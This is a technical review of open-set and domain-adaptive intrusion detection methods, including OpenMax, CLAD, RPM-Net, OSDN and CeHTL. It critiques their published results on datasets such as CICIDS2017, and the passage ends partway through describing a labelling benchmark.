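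The company could set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on the building's own unlabelled traffic. When the average benign score is 1, this raises the threshold to about 3.33 and brings false alerts back to 10,000, but the detector catches only 37 of the 100 botnet flows. The method also caps alerts at 1% of the building's traffic, which limits recall on a common attack, as complete alignment does.

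### Extreme value theory and OpenMax

A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is hard to estimate from a few thousand records, because almost none of them are that extreme. Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, their distribution approaches one of three known families as the sample grows, whatever the rest of the data look like. A researcher can therefore fit a curve to the most extreme known records and use it to judge records that are more extreme still.

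OpenMax, the method of Bendale and Boult, applies this idea to the raw class scores of a trained network. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) calls it the first deep open-set classifier that needed no background examples in training. It works as follows:

1. For each known class, average the vectors of raw scores (v₁, …, v_K) over the training records that the network classifies correctly. This gives the class's mean activation vector.
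2. Measure how far each of those records lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, one of the three families, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
3. For a new record, take the m classes with the highest raw scores. For each one, use the Weibull curve to find F, the probability that a record of that class would lie closer to the mean than the new record does.
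4. Multiply the raw score of the class ranked i by w = 1 − F · (m − i)/m. The further the record lies from the class, the more its score shrinks.
5. Add up everything removed from the raw scores and make the total the raw score for "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all K + 1 scores. Reject the record if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a fixed threshold.

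(The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F where the text describes F. Taken literally, it would penalise the records closest to a class.)

Suppose m = 3 and the flow with raw scores of 6 for benign, 3 for scanning and 1 for denial of service has F = 0.9 for both benign and scanning, meaning that it lies further out than 90% of what either curve describes. The benign score is multiplied by 1 − 0.9 · 2/3 = 0.4 and falls to 2.4. The scanning score is multiplied by 0.7 and falls to 2.1, while the denial-of-service score stays at 1. The total removed, 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5, becomes the score for "unknown". After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 80% and benign only 10%, down from 94.6%.

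Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool the network. Its F1 score was about 4% better than the best probability threshold's. Fitting the curves to more than 20 distances made it reject more unknown images but also more known ones. They found that it would probably not reject an unknown class that was only a slight variant of a known one, such as another species of shark. This is a serious weakness in attack detection if most new attacks are variants of old ones, as some experts cited by Tavallaee and colleagues believe.

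Extreme value theory still requires choosing a threshold. Xu and Klabjan (2021), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Extreme Value Theory*, fit an extreme value distribution to the highest entropies among source records and reject a target record if its entropy lies beyond the midpoint of that curve. If they fitted the curve to the top 4% of source records, this rule would flag about 2% of the source, and choosing a different percentage would change that rate. The curve also describes only the source, so in the example with shifted scores, even a perfect fit to the office data would give the wrong false-alarm rate in the building.

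### Intrusion detectors that do not adapt

Cruz and colleagues applied extreme value theory to intrusion detection in 2017 with the W-SVM, a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin) whose probabilities come from Weibull curves. These probabilities fall to zero far from the training data, while those of the ordinary version they compared it with can stay close to 100% at any distance. Once both could reject records, their overall accuracy on KDD'99 was the same, so Cruz and colleagues weighted accuracy on unknown attacks separately. The W-SVM scored higher once that weight reached about 7%. They presented the result as a check on the theory because the dataset was too old to represent a modern network.

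The 2021 classifier of Souza and colleagues sorts each feature into up to 30 bins and learns how typical every value, and every pair of values, is for each class. A flow's energy in a class is

E = −Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σᵢ₍<ⱼ₎ eᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the bin of feature i, and h and e are large for typical values and pairs. Despite the name, this is a different quantity from the energy of a neural network. The classifier picks the class with the lowest energy and labels the flow "suspicious" if even that energy exceeds the class's threshold. Souza and colleagues removed one attack class at a time from the CICIDS2017 training data. The classifier flagged the large majority of flows from most missing classes, but missed nearly all botnet, port scan and web attack flows.

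*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, January 2026) introduced CLAD, which trains on known attacks without modelling what attacks have in common. It pulls the representations of benign flows together and pushes known attacks to the opposite side of a sphere. The novelty score is −z · μ, where z is a flow's representation and μ is the centre of the benign flows, so anything far from benign traffic counts as an attack. An extension, CLOSR, repeats this for every known class. CLOSR separated unknown attacks from known traffic with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.720 for OpenMax and 0.570 for a one-versus-rest network.

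CLAD may separate unseen attacks from benign traffic by only a narrow margin. In a separate analysis, Wilkie and colleagues withheld two other attack classes and measured distances from the benign centre on a scale from 0 to 2. Benign flows averaged 0.004, withheld attacks 0.043 and known attacks 1.92. A small shift in background traffic could therefore move benign flows farther from the centre than the withheld attacks.

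*RPM-Net* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the reverse approach. It gives each known class a "reciprocal point", which represents what the class is not. Training pushes records away from the point of their own class, leaving a space in the middle for unknown attacks. A record's score is its distance from the farthest reciprocal point, and the record counts as unknown if that distance is too small. The rule sets no upper limit on the distance, so an unfamiliar record that lands far from every point would count as known.

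On CICIDS2017, RPM-Net and EVM, an older method based on extreme value theory, both had an AUROC of 0.960. RPM-Net's AUPRC for unknown attacks was 0.65, compared with 0.30 for EVM, so it ranked far fewer known records among its most suspicious ones. The experiment set aside two further attack classes for validation. If Zhang and colleagues used them to set the threshold, RPM-Net benefited from labelled data that would not be available on a new network.

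A network can be very sure of a wrong answer when a new class resembles an old one. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, November 2025) addresses this overconfidence by adding random noise to a trained network's parameters several times and measuring how much its predictions change. Perhaps surprisingly, predictions changed more for known records than for unknown ones, so the method labels a record unknown if its predictions stay stable. It then trains two more classifiers, using the records it has just flagged as examples of unknown classes.

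Those later stages use the unlabelled test records, which moves the method away from pure open-set recognition. They raised overall accuracy on two industrial datasets, from 72.0% with noise alone to 99.96% on SCADA and from 73.0% to 95.3% on GAS, but made no difference on a third, ELECTRA. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset using validation data that contained records from the same unknown classes as the test data.

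| Detector | Dataset | Held-out attacks | Result on held-out attacks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-SVM | KDD'99 | Types that occur only in the test set | No separate recall | Not given |
| Energy-based flow classifier | CICIDS2017 | Each attack class in turn | Most classes flagged, three missed | About 5% by design |
| CLAD | LYCOS-IDS2017 | Heartbleed, SQL injection | Recall set at 95% | 0.73% and 0.33% of benign flows |
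| RPM-Net | CICIDS2017 | Four classes, not named | AUROC 0.960 | Not given |
| RPM-Net | UNSW-NB15 | Three classes, not named | AUROC 0.868 | Not given |
| Noise method | SCADA, GAS, ELECTRA | A random half of the classes, not named | Recall of 100%, 88.7% and 100% | Not given |

The unnamed UNSW-NB15 classes must be three of exploits, fuzzers, reconnaissance and shellcode, because the others were known. The noise method's published accuracy and recall are consistent with each other if recall means the share of known records handled correctly. If so, the method wrongly rejected at most about 1% of known records in each dataset.

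CLAD has the clearest false-alarm figures, but they come from thresholds chosen to catch 95% of each held-out attack, which requires labels for that attack. Wilkie and colleagues suggest that operators set the threshold on benign validation traffic instead. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.33% would produce 3,300 false alerts a day on a network with a million benign flows a day.

### Why some attacks are easier than others

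A new attack may differ from benign traffic or from the attacks in the training data. Detectors rely on these two differences to varying degrees, so an attack that one detector catches easily can be nearly impossible for another to catch. The table shows how much benign traffic four of the detectors that Wilkie and colleagues tested had to flag to catch 95% of each held-out attack.

| Held-out attack | Ordinary neural network | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with compact benign class | CLAD |
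|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 99.4% | 2.3% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| SQL injection | 0.55% | 34.7% | 34.4% | 0.33% |

Heartbleed looks unlike benign traffic, so both autoencoders detect it easily. The ordinary network, which learned to separate benign flows from known attacks, ranks it as more benign than nearly everything else. The results reverse for SQL injection, which the ordinary network detects well and the autoencoders detect poorly, probably because it resembles the two other web attacks in the training data. CLAD does well on both, but these classes are so small that a few flows can change the result.

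A test on held-out attacks can be easier than it looks if the training data contains similar attacks. In *Detecting Unknown Attacks in IoT Environments*, Farrukh, Khan and colleagues (2023) turned packet contents from CICIDS2017 into images and split benign traffic into seven clusters, because a single benign class was too varied. Their detector caught 88% of records from five held-out attacks: DoS Hulk, slowloris, Slowhttptest, SQL injection and botnet. The training data contained another DoS attack, DDoS and two other web attacks, so only the botnet had no similar attack in training. The 88% covers all five attacks together and doesn't show the detection rate for the botnet alone.

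Detection also depends on the features used. Souza and colleagues said their classifier missed botnet, port scan and web attack flows because detecting them requires inspecting packet contents. But when they ran the same classifier on a version of CICIDS2017 with features taken from packet headers, the AUROC for botnet traffic was 0.992. Results for slow DoS attacks were worse with the header features. The classifier recognised about 80% of these attacks with the original features, but with the header features its AUROC was only 0.693 for slowloris and 0.658 for Slowhttptest. The two versions also divide traffic into records differently (one has 11 Heartbleed records and the other has 9,859), so the features may not explain the whole change.

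The highest class probability did badly in the same experiment. Its AUROC was below 0.5 for five of the six held-out attacks and only 0.093 for Slowhttptest, which means the network was usually more confident about the new attack than about known traffic.

A detector can mistake records from many new classes for a known class that is poorly defined. In *From Flows to Functions*, the classifier rejected ten of 22 unseen device types more than 99% of the time and three others more than half the time. It labelled about 80% of the unseen traffic it accepted as one of two known devices, a camera and a smart speaker. An attack detector with broad benign classes could similarly label unseen attacks as benign, which would have worse consequences.

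So many factors affect the results that testing a single choice of held-out attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector works. Lian and Guerra-Manzanares tested every split of the 14 attacks in Edge-IIoTset into known and unknown groups at five different group sizes, including all 3,432 even splits. The best method for unknown attacks, which compares how densely records are packed around a given record and around its neighbours, had an average recall of 88.2% with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. The best method for known attacks, the mixture of clusters, recognised 81.3% of them. These figures come from separate detectors, so they do not show that one detector can achieve both.

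### The missing test on a second network

Each detector in the results table was trained on one dataset and tested on new attacks from the same dataset. RPM-Net and the noise method were tested on several datasets, but their developers trained a new model for each. This tests whether a design works when retrained on different datasets, but not whether a trained detector still works on another network. Wilkie and colleagues leave that test to future work.

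Tran and colleagues moved a model from CICIDS2017 to ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of smart-device traffic. They retrained parts of the model on labelled records from ACI-IoT-2023, and needed about 16,000 of them, roughly half the training set, to beat ordinary neural networks. The experiment shows that some of the model was reusable, but because it relied on labels from the new network, it did not test whether the model could recognise an unseen class in an unfamiliar network.

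So none of these studies reports both recall on a new attack and false alarms on benign traffic from a second network. Recall alone would be misleading in that setting, because background shift can raise the novelty scores of both harmless and malicious traffic.

### Artificial unknown examples

Some researchers train the detector with stand-ins for unknown classes. The simplest stand-ins are real records from classes left out of the known set. Xu and Klabjan used digits 0 to 3 as known classes, trained the network to make its predictions for digits 4 to 6 as uncertain as possible, and tested it on digits 7 to 9. A security team could do the same with old attacks it no longer needs to identify by name, though a new attack, such as a botnet, might not resemble them.

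Other methods generate examples of the unknown class. A generative adversarial network trains two components against each other: a generator that produces artificial records and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) adds such synthetic images to OpenMax to represent the unknown class. Wu and colleagues' network for intrusion data also trains on generated unknowns.

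*RFG-HELAD* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator with two discriminators to treat all known traffic as one large class and the generated records as another. It classifies a new flow by measuring its distance to nearby training records in the resulting representation. Zhong and colleagues criticise earlier detectors because their artificial negative examples do not represent real unknown attacks, and because real attacks may only partly fit extreme value theory. But the RFG-HELAD generator also learns only from known traffic, so its records are still a guess about where new attacks will appear.

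Generated records can represent the empty space around the known classes. Training on them discourages a network from extending the "scanning" or "benign" region indefinitely, which should help it reject attacks that fall in that space. Generated records can't represent an attack that imitates benign traffic, because a generated record in the benign region would train the detector to reject ordinary flows. They may also be too easy to reject. A generator that ignores how flow features depend on each other could produce a record with three packets and a total size of two bytes, which no real attack would create.

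Artificial unknowns also don't help when the detector is moved to a new building. Thermostat reports fall outside the office's known classes, so a detector trained to reject everything outside those classes will reject them too. Tuning a threshold on artificial unknowns has the same limit. Bendale and Boult used sample unknown images only to calibrate OpenMax roughly, because no experiment can cover every class a detector might encounter.

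## How well do methods built for intrusion data work?

Wu and colleagues' 2023 evaluation of their Open Set Dandelion Network (OSDN) is the most detailed test of open-set domain adaptation on intrusion data. OSDN transfers knowledge from labelled computer-network datasets to unlabelled smart-device datasets with different features. It clearly outscored three earlier open-set methods, but the published figures don't show how many unknown attacks it recognised or how many false alarms it raised. Most other work on unseen attacks addresses a related problem that has no "unknown" class.

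### How OSDN represents traffic

In one experiment, source records have 40 features and target records have 10, so a single network can't take both as input. OSDN scales every record to length 1 and gives each domain its own projector, a one-layer network that converts a record into a representation. Both projectors produce representations with the same number of dimensions, so one classifier with K + 1 outputs can serve both domains.

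OSDN compares representations by direction. The distance between a record z and a class centre μ is 1 − cos(z, μ), which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The "dandelion" in its name describes the intended shape: each known class should form a tight cluster, like a tuft on a dandelion head, with unknown attacks in the gaps between clusters.

The centre of a source class is the average of its labelled records. The target has no labels, so OSDN gives each target record a provisional class. It first finds the largest deviation within each source class i:

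dᵢ = max [1 − cos(z, μᵢ)], over all source records z in class i

OSDN then assigns a target record to the nearest class centre if the distance is at most dᵢ, and otherwise labels it "unknown". This rule does not require knowing the number of new classes or the unknown share α. OSDN also does not try to pull the unknown records together, because Wu and colleagues expect that forcing different new attacks into one place would cause negative transfer.

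### One outlier can widen a class

Suppose all the office scans lie within 10° of the scanning centre, so the limit for that class is 1 − cos 10° = 0.015. The company then adds one unusual scan 40° from the centre. Because there are thousands of scans, the new one barely moves the centre, but it raises the limit to 1 − cos 40° = 0.234. The table shows what happens to three records from the building if no other class centre is nearer.

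| Record | Angle from the scanning centre | Distance | Limit of 0.015 | Limit of 0.234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scan | 8° | 0.010 | Scanning | Scanning |
| Scan altered by the new network | 20° | 0.060 | Unknown | Scanning |
| Botnet flow | 35° | 0.181 | Unknown | Scanning |

The wider limit correctly accepts the altered scan, but it also accepts the botnet flow. Because the limit depends on one record, a single labelling error in the source can set it, and adding office data tends to widen the limit for every class. A high percentile of the distances would be less sensitive to individual records than the maximum, but it would reject a few known records.

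The limits appear wide in practice. Wu and colleagues plotted the average largest deviation after training, which for CICIDS2017 to BoT-IoT is between about 0.40 and 0.50, or 53° to 60°. The average cosine between class centres for the same task is at most 0.25, so the centres are typically about 76° apart or more. If two centres are 80° apart and each class accepts records within 53°, the accepted regions overlap and leave no gap on the shortest path between the centres. Unknown attacks may still fall outside the accepted regions, because a representation with many dimensions has far more directions than a plane.

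The distance rule determines which target records help define each class during training, while the classifier makes the final prediction. If the rule accepts a botnet flow as a scan, that flow is used to align the scan class.

### How training shapes the classes

OSDN uses angular separation to move the known classes apart. It averages the cosine between every pair of class centres and trains the projectors to reduce that average, separately in the source and the target.

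Graph alignment then gives the two domains the same arrangement of classes. For each domain, OSDN builds a graph whose points are the class centres and the origin, and records the squared distances between them. An existing algorithm, Feather, converts each graph into a list of numbers, and training reduces the difference between the two lists. Matching arrangements don't guarantee matching classes, because the arrangement would look the same if the building's benign and scanning centres swapped places. This step therefore relies on the distance rule having assigned most records correctly.

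To make each class compact, OSDN pools the records from both domains and builds ten small graphs, each from one randomly chosen record per known class. A discriminator learns to tell these sampled graphs from graphs of the class centres, while a gradient reversal layer trains the projectors to make the two indistinguishable, which happens when every record lies close to its class centre. OSDN includes target records under their provisional classes, so this step can also pull a botnet flow misassigned to the scan class towards the real scans.

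OSDN generates 100 artificial points in the gaps between source classes and labels them "unknown" to train the classifier. It does not train the classifier on the target records that the distance rule rejected. Even if the company's unlabelled data contains thousands of botnet flows, the classifier still learns about novelty from artificial points based on the office data. This gives up part of the advantage that open-set adaptation has over open-set recognition.

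The last part, semantic correction, is the hardest to justify. For each known class, OSDN averages the classifier's predicted probabilities separately over the source records and over the target records provisionally assigned to that class. It then reduces the cosine similarity between the source average of class i and the target average of class j. This makes sense when the classes differ, but the loss also includes i = j, so it pushes predictions for the building's scans away from predictions for office scans.

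Wu and colleagues defend pushing the two averages apart as a way to expose weak classes. If this easily spoils the predictions for a class, they reason, that class must be easy to confuse with others, and angular separation can then correct the problem. But the separation loss weights every pair of classes equally, so any such correction has to happen indirectly through the shared representation.

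The effect is sizeable. With three known classes, three of the loss's six terms compare a class with itself. Suppose the classifier gives office scans average probabilities of 0.90 for scanning and 0.05 for each of the other two classes. If the building's scans have the same averages, the cosine is 1, the worst possible value for this loss. If their average probability of scanning falls to 0.10 and the other two rise to 0.45 each, the cosine improves to 0.23, although the classifier now misclassifies them.

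The complete loss is a weighted sum. Wu and colleagues use Greek letters for the weights, including α and β, which have other meanings here. With their default values, it is

L = 0.8 · L_class + 0.1 · L_unknown + 0.75 · (L_sep,s + L_sep,t) + 0.001 · L_graph + L_correct + L_compact

where L_class is the classification loss on source records, L_unknown is the loss on generated unknowns, and the other terms follow the order above, except that compactness comes last. The discriminator maximises L_compact while the rest of the network minimises it.

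### What OSDN achieved

Wu and colleagues tested OSDN on nine tasks. The sources were NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, and the targets were BoT-IoT and data from two ToN-IoT devices, a GPS tracker and a weather meter. The baselines were PGL, SR-OSDA (Jing and colleagues' method) and AMS, which also separates classes by angle. The table gives OSDN's accuracy, then the best baseline's on the same task. "Naming" means choosing the correct class, while "attack or benign" merges all attacks, known and unknown, into one class.

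| Source and target | Openness | Naming | Attack or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD to GPS tracker | 0.20 | 75.8% / 44.0% | 90.1% / 57.1% |
| NSL-KDD to GPS tracker | 0.60 | 76.2% / 44.0% | 89.9% / 57.2% |
| NSL-KDD to weather meter | 0.71 | 75.1% / 38.4% | 78.3% / 59.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 to weather meter | 0.40 | 61.8% / 43.9% | 64.5% / 58.4% |
| CICIDS2017 to weather meter | 0.33 | 56.4% / 45.1% | 64.9% / 61.4% |
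| CICIDS2017 to weather meter | 0.50 | 59.2% / 45.6% | 63.1% / 62.2% |
| CICIDS2017 to weather meter | 0.66 | 57.3% / 41.4% | 62.3% / 60.1% |
| NSL-KDD to BoT-IoT | 0.50 | 53.8% / 43.1% | 67.4% / 62.5% |
| CICIDS2017 to BoT-IoT | 0.50 | 56.2% / 51.5% | 69.6% / 67.7% |

OSDN averaged 63.5% for naming the class, compared with 42.6% for PGL, the best baseline on that task. It averaged 72.2% for separating attacks from benign records, where the best baseline, AMS, averaged 59.3%. The 16.9% improvement in the paper's abstract is the mean of these two leads, 20.9 and 12.9 percentage points.

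Much of OSDN's lead comes from the three tasks that go from NSL-KDD to ToN-IoT devices. On those tasks, it beat the best baseline by an average of 33.6 points at naming the class and 28.2 points at telling attacks from benign traffic. On the other six tasks, the average leads were 12.3 and 3.3 points, so OSDN was usually only slightly better than an existing method at the simpler job of detecting attacks.

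OSDN was also fast, taking about 0.1 milliseconds to classify a record, compared with about 1.6 for the two baselines that Wu and colleagues timed. At that speed, OSDN could process a million records in under two minutes.

To find out which parts matter, they removed one at a time and averaged the accuracy over three tasks.

| Version | Naming | Attack or benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full OSDN | 70.7% | 75.7% |
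| No generated unknowns | 65.4% | 72.2% |
| No angular separation in either domain | 64.6% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary domain discriminator instead of sampled graphs | 62.2% | 70.1% |
| No sampled graphs | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| No graph alignment | 60.2% | 69.2% |
| No semantic correction | 50.5% | 64.7% |
| No adaptation | 43.4% | 58.3% |

Adaptation as a whole added 27 points to naming accuracy. This is the best evidence for OSDN because it compares versions of the same design. Using an ordinary domain discriminator to align individual records, as DANN does, added only one point over using no discriminator.

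Semantic correction has the largest effect of any single part, despite its odd treatment of matching classes. Wu and colleagues don't report a test that keeps this loss but drops the terms that compare a class with itself, so it is unclear whether those terms help or whether the rest of the loss outweighs their harm.

### How far to trust the margins

The baselines are weak. For naming the class, OSDN without adaptation scored 44.2% from UNSW-NB15 to the weather meter and 43.2% from NSL-KDD to the same device. Both scores beat all three published baselines, whose best results were 43.9% and 38.4%. If a model without adaptation can do that, a large lead over those baselines says little about how good OSDN's adaptation is. (On attack against benign, the unadapted version fell slightly behind the best baseline on both tasks.)

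Some baseline scores look like the result of giving nearly every record the same label. AMS and PGL both scored exactly 57.14% for attack against benign when transferring from NSL-KDD to the GPS tracker with an openness of 0.20. If 57.14% of the records belonged to one class, a detector that always predicted that class would get the same score, and its F1, weighted by class size, would be 0.416. AMS had an F1 of 0.416 when CICIDS2017 replaced NSL-KDD as the source. Wu and colleagues don't give the share of attacks in the GPS data, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but it would account for OSDN's large lead on that device.

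A classifier trained on 31 NSL-KDD features can't process weather-meter records until something converts them, and the paper doesn't explain how the unadapted version did this. If it used an untrained projector, 43% is a weak baseline.

The published results don't show how well OSDN recognises new attacks. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not recall on unknown records or the false-alarm rate. Recall weighted by class size equals accuracy, so it adds no information. If 10% of target records are unknown, an overall accuracy of 63.5% could mean that OSDN correctly classified every unknown record and 59.4% of the known ones, or no unknown records and 70.6% of the known ones.

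The experiment without generated unknowns suggests that recognising new attacks contributed little to the scores. With no training examples of "unknown", the classifier probably rejected very few records. It still labelled 72.4% of records correctly on the task from CICIDS2017 to the GPS tracker, where openness was 0.71, and the full model scored 2.8 points higher. If the classifier rejected none, unknown attacks made up at most 27.6% of the records, even though they made up most of the classes.

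OSDN's accuracy on the GPS tracker hardly changed when openness rose from 0.20 to 0.60. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but fewer confusions among known classes could have hidden a growing number of missed unknowns. An openness of 0.20 can mean four known classes and one unknown, while 0.60 can mean two known and three unknown, which leaves the detector fewer known classes to confuse. The share of unknowns may also have changed.

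OSDN was wrong about whether a record was an attack 28% of the time on average, and 10% of the time on its best task. These figures combine missed attacks and false alarms, so its false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

Wu and colleagues chose OSDN's settings by grid search with cross-validation, which normally means comparing predictions with labels. They don't say which labels they used, although the target is supposed to have none. Tuning probably doesn't account for OSDN's whole lead, because they used the same settings for all nine tasks and OSDN stayed ahead of the best baseline under nearly all the alternatives they plotted. They also kept only the ten most informative features of BoT-IoT, on the advice of its makers, which a company with an unlabelled network wouldn't have.

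Some of the targets may not have been network traffic. ToN-IoT contains both traffic and sensor readings, and the paper doesn't list the features taken from the GPS tracker and the weather meter. If they were sensor readings, those seven tasks tested whether knowledge of packet counts and connection times helps to interpret positions and temperatures. That is harder to relate to a company moving its detector to another building.

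### Transfer between attack types on one network

In *Transfer learning for detecting unknown network attacks*, Zhao, Shetty and colleagues (2019) studied a narrower problem, in which the detector only has to separate attacks from benign traffic. Their source data contain benign traffic and one kind of attack, such as denial of service, while their unlabelled target data contain benign traffic and another kind, such as probing. Both come from NSL-KDD and represent the same network at different times.

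Their first method, HeTL, looks for representations V_S and V_T of the source data S and target data T by minimising

‖S − V_S P_S‖² + ‖T − V_T P_T‖² + λ‖V_T − V_S‖²

The matrices P_S and P_T convert the representations back to the original features, so the first two terms preserve the information in each dataset. The term with λ makes the representations similar row by row, comparing the first source record with the first target record and so on, so the result depends on the order of the records. If benign source rows line up with attack rows in the target, HeTL makes the representations of benign traffic and attacks similar.

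CeHTL, the later version, first tries to put the source and target data in matching order. It splits the target into two clusters, pairs each with the more similar source class, and sorts both datasets so that the paired groups line up. An ordinary classifier then trains on the new source representations and labels the target.

Aligning the two domains works best when attacks are equally common in both. Suppose each domain has 1,000 records, with 500 attacks in the source and 100 in the target. Even with perfect clusters, 400 benign target records line up with source attacks. Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of benign and attack records in their main experiments. When they varied the share of attacks, every method had a lower F1 at 10%.

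On the three main tasks, the ordinary classifiers had accuracies of 0.47 to 0.74. HeTL and CeHTL exceeded 0.70, and CeHTL reached 0.88. When the researchers added transfers between individual attack types, CeHTL did best on ten of 14 tasks. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, CeHTL had an AUROC of 0.93 when transferring from denial-of-service to probing attacks, compared with 0.82 for HeTL, and 0.91 when transferring from probing to remote-to-local attacks, compared with 0.65 for HeTL.

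These results show that unlabelled examples of a new attack can help a detector flag it. They don't show whether the detector would still work if benign traffic changed too, because all the benign records come from the same simulated network.

### Industrial systems and robots

Wang's 2026 method for industrial control systems resembles CeHTL, but it transfers between a gas system and a water system, so both the benign traffic and the attack change. It represents each cluster by its most central record instead of an average, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. In ten runs on each of two tasks, clustering raised accuracy by up to 26% over the same approach without clustering.

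The unadapted models generally did better when the gas system was the source. Wang suggests that gas traffic has more informative features, such as pipeline pressure and controller settings, whereas water traffic mainly gives the target water level. If so, a company with several labelled networks might gain more from choosing the right source than from changing the algorithm.

Wang's method and CeHTL both have a weakness when the two domains have different features. They reduce each domain separately with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and then measure distances between clusters from the two domains. But the sign of each direction is arbitrary. If benign traffic lies at −3 and attacks at +3 in the source, the analysis could equally well put benign traffic at +3 and attacks at −3 in the target. The nearest-cluster rule would then match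 every group with the wrong class. Neither paper explains how its method avoids this, and an operator without target labels would have no easy way to notice the error.

*Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025) adapts a model from labelled network traffic to unlabelled data from a robot system, which also includes records from the operating system and the robot software. The source attacks include SQL injection and backdoors, while the target attacks are on the robot software, such as crashing one of its processes. The model trains one encoder for each domain, aligns their outputs with a domain discriminator and groups them into two clusters, benign and attack. Because the target has no labels to define similarity, the model treats target records close together in time as similar.

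The adapted model reached 87.9% accuracy on the robot data, with 95.4% recall. A simple mixture model trained on benign data is listed with 94.7% accuracy, 94.7% precision and 100% recall, which is possible only if it flagged every record and 94.7% of them were attacks. The adapted model's figures imply that about 73% of its test records were attacks, so the two models probably weren't tested on the same data. This makes it hard to say whether adaptation beat the simpler approach.

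*Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (Pasdar, Kasra Kermanshahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for military networks, where each zone has its own traffic and unreliable links. A shared model makes the initial prediction. Each zone then trains a small add-on, partly on pseudo-labels, and sends only model updates to the other zones. An autoencoder provides a separate novelty score.

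One study left man-in-the-middle, DoS and DDoS attacks out of the labelled training data from ToN-IoT and introduced them when the zones began to adapt. Leaving out both DoS and DDoS meant that the model could not use labelled examples of one to recognise the other. The best accuracy on the unseen attacks was 83.2%, and the same procedure on UNSW-NB15 reached 71.6%. The zones are parts of one dataset, so they probably differ less than two separately recorded networks would.

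### Training without target traffic

*TriFusion-IDS* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) uses written descriptions of the attacks instead of target traffic. The model learns to place a flow close to the description of its class. It classifies a flow from another dataset by comparing it with the description of benign traffic and with the average of all the attack descriptions, including those of attacks absent from the source. An operator therefore has to know which new attacks to describe, and the model still labels each flow only as benign or attack.

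Results depended heavily on the pair of datasets. With all the training data, the model had an F1 of 90.4% from UNSW-NB15 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but 57.9% from UNSW-NB15 to ToN-IoT. From ToN-IoT to UNSW-NB15, its accuracy was 93.7% but its F1 was 60.0%. TabNet, an ordinary neural network for tabular data that uses no descriptions, had a slightly higher F1 of 62.9%.

Domain generalisation doesn't need descriptions either, but it does need several labelled sources. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on three intrusion datasets at a time, tested it on a fourth and rejected records it classified with low confidence. When NDSec-1 was the test set, port scans were the unknown class, and the model rejected 41.7% of them. CICIDS2017, one of the training sets, also contains port scans, so the class was new to the model only if the researchers had removed those records before training.

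*OpenTriIDS* applies open-set recognition to smart-device traffic. It sorts the traffic by the model's confidence to detect unknown attacks, and it treats closed-set and open-set tests as separate kinds of evidence.

### Which methods are open-set adaptation?

OSDN is the only method in the table that does open-set adaptation in the strict sense. The others can all raise an alarm about a new attack, but none has an "unknown" output.

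| Method | Target data in training | Attacks missing from the source labels | "Unknown" output | Strict open-set adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSDN | Unlabelled records from another dataset | Some of the target's attacks | Yes | Yes |
| HeTL and CeHTL | Unlabelled records from the same dataset | All of the target's attacks | No | No |
| Wang's method | Unlabelled records from another industrial system | All of the target's attacks | No | No |
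| Boone and Afghah's model | Unlabelled records from a robot system | Attacks on the robot software, among others | No | No |
| Pasdar and colleagues' detector | Local traffic, partly pseudo-labelled | Man-in-the-middle, DoS and DDoS | No | No |
| TriFusion-IDS | None, only descriptions of attacks | Some of the target's attacks | No | No |

Few later studies attempt the strict version. *Unknown Computerized-Attack Recognition via Open-Set Circumstance-Adaptive Learning Approach* (2025) applies open-set domain adaptation to threats hidden in the data of mobile and embedded devices. The researchers tested the method on handwritten characters and their own device data, but the abstract gives no detection rates. They leave open which threat data would suit such a test.

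Researchers who take other approaches to unseen attacks still cite OSDN as the example of open-set adaptation. *Detecting Unseen IoT Attacks with Calibrated Dual Evidence Under Low False-Positive Budget* does so, and notes that adaptation methods depend on samples, labels or feedback from the target. If the botnet reaches the building only after the company has collected its unlabelled traffic, OSDN's only preparation for the botnet is the unknowns it generates. Wu and colleagues did not test that case separately.

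## Is adaptation worth more than labelling some target traffic?

The company could skip adaptation, have its analysts label a few thousand flows from the building, and train a new detector on them. In a 2026 benchmark where both options used the same labels, this simpler approach usually matched or beat adaptation. But the benchmark covers only known classes. Before analysts can label a rare new attack, they have to find an example, and a detector that rejects unfamiliar records can help.

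### A comparison with equal labels

Chizari and colleagues ran this comparison in *Closed-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation for IoT Intrusion Detection*, the benchmark with the five-class scheme. All eight settings use Edge-IIoTset as the main target. The four sources are CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15, CICIDS2017 combined with UNSW-NB15, and CICIDS2017 combined with NSL-KDD. Each source appears twice, once with only the shared features and once with the missing features filled in.

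The adaptation methods received 100,000 unlabelled target records and 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 labelled ones (ratios of 1:50, 1:10 and 1:5). The test set had another 200,000 records. Chizari and colleagues consider 20,000 labels roughly the most a small security team could produce by hand. At one minute per flow, labelling that many would take 333 hours. They ran every experiment with 20 random seeds, and within each run adaptation and direct training used the same labelled records.

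The benchmark compares each method with four reference points:

- a model trained only on the source
- CORAL, which aligns covariances and uses no target labels
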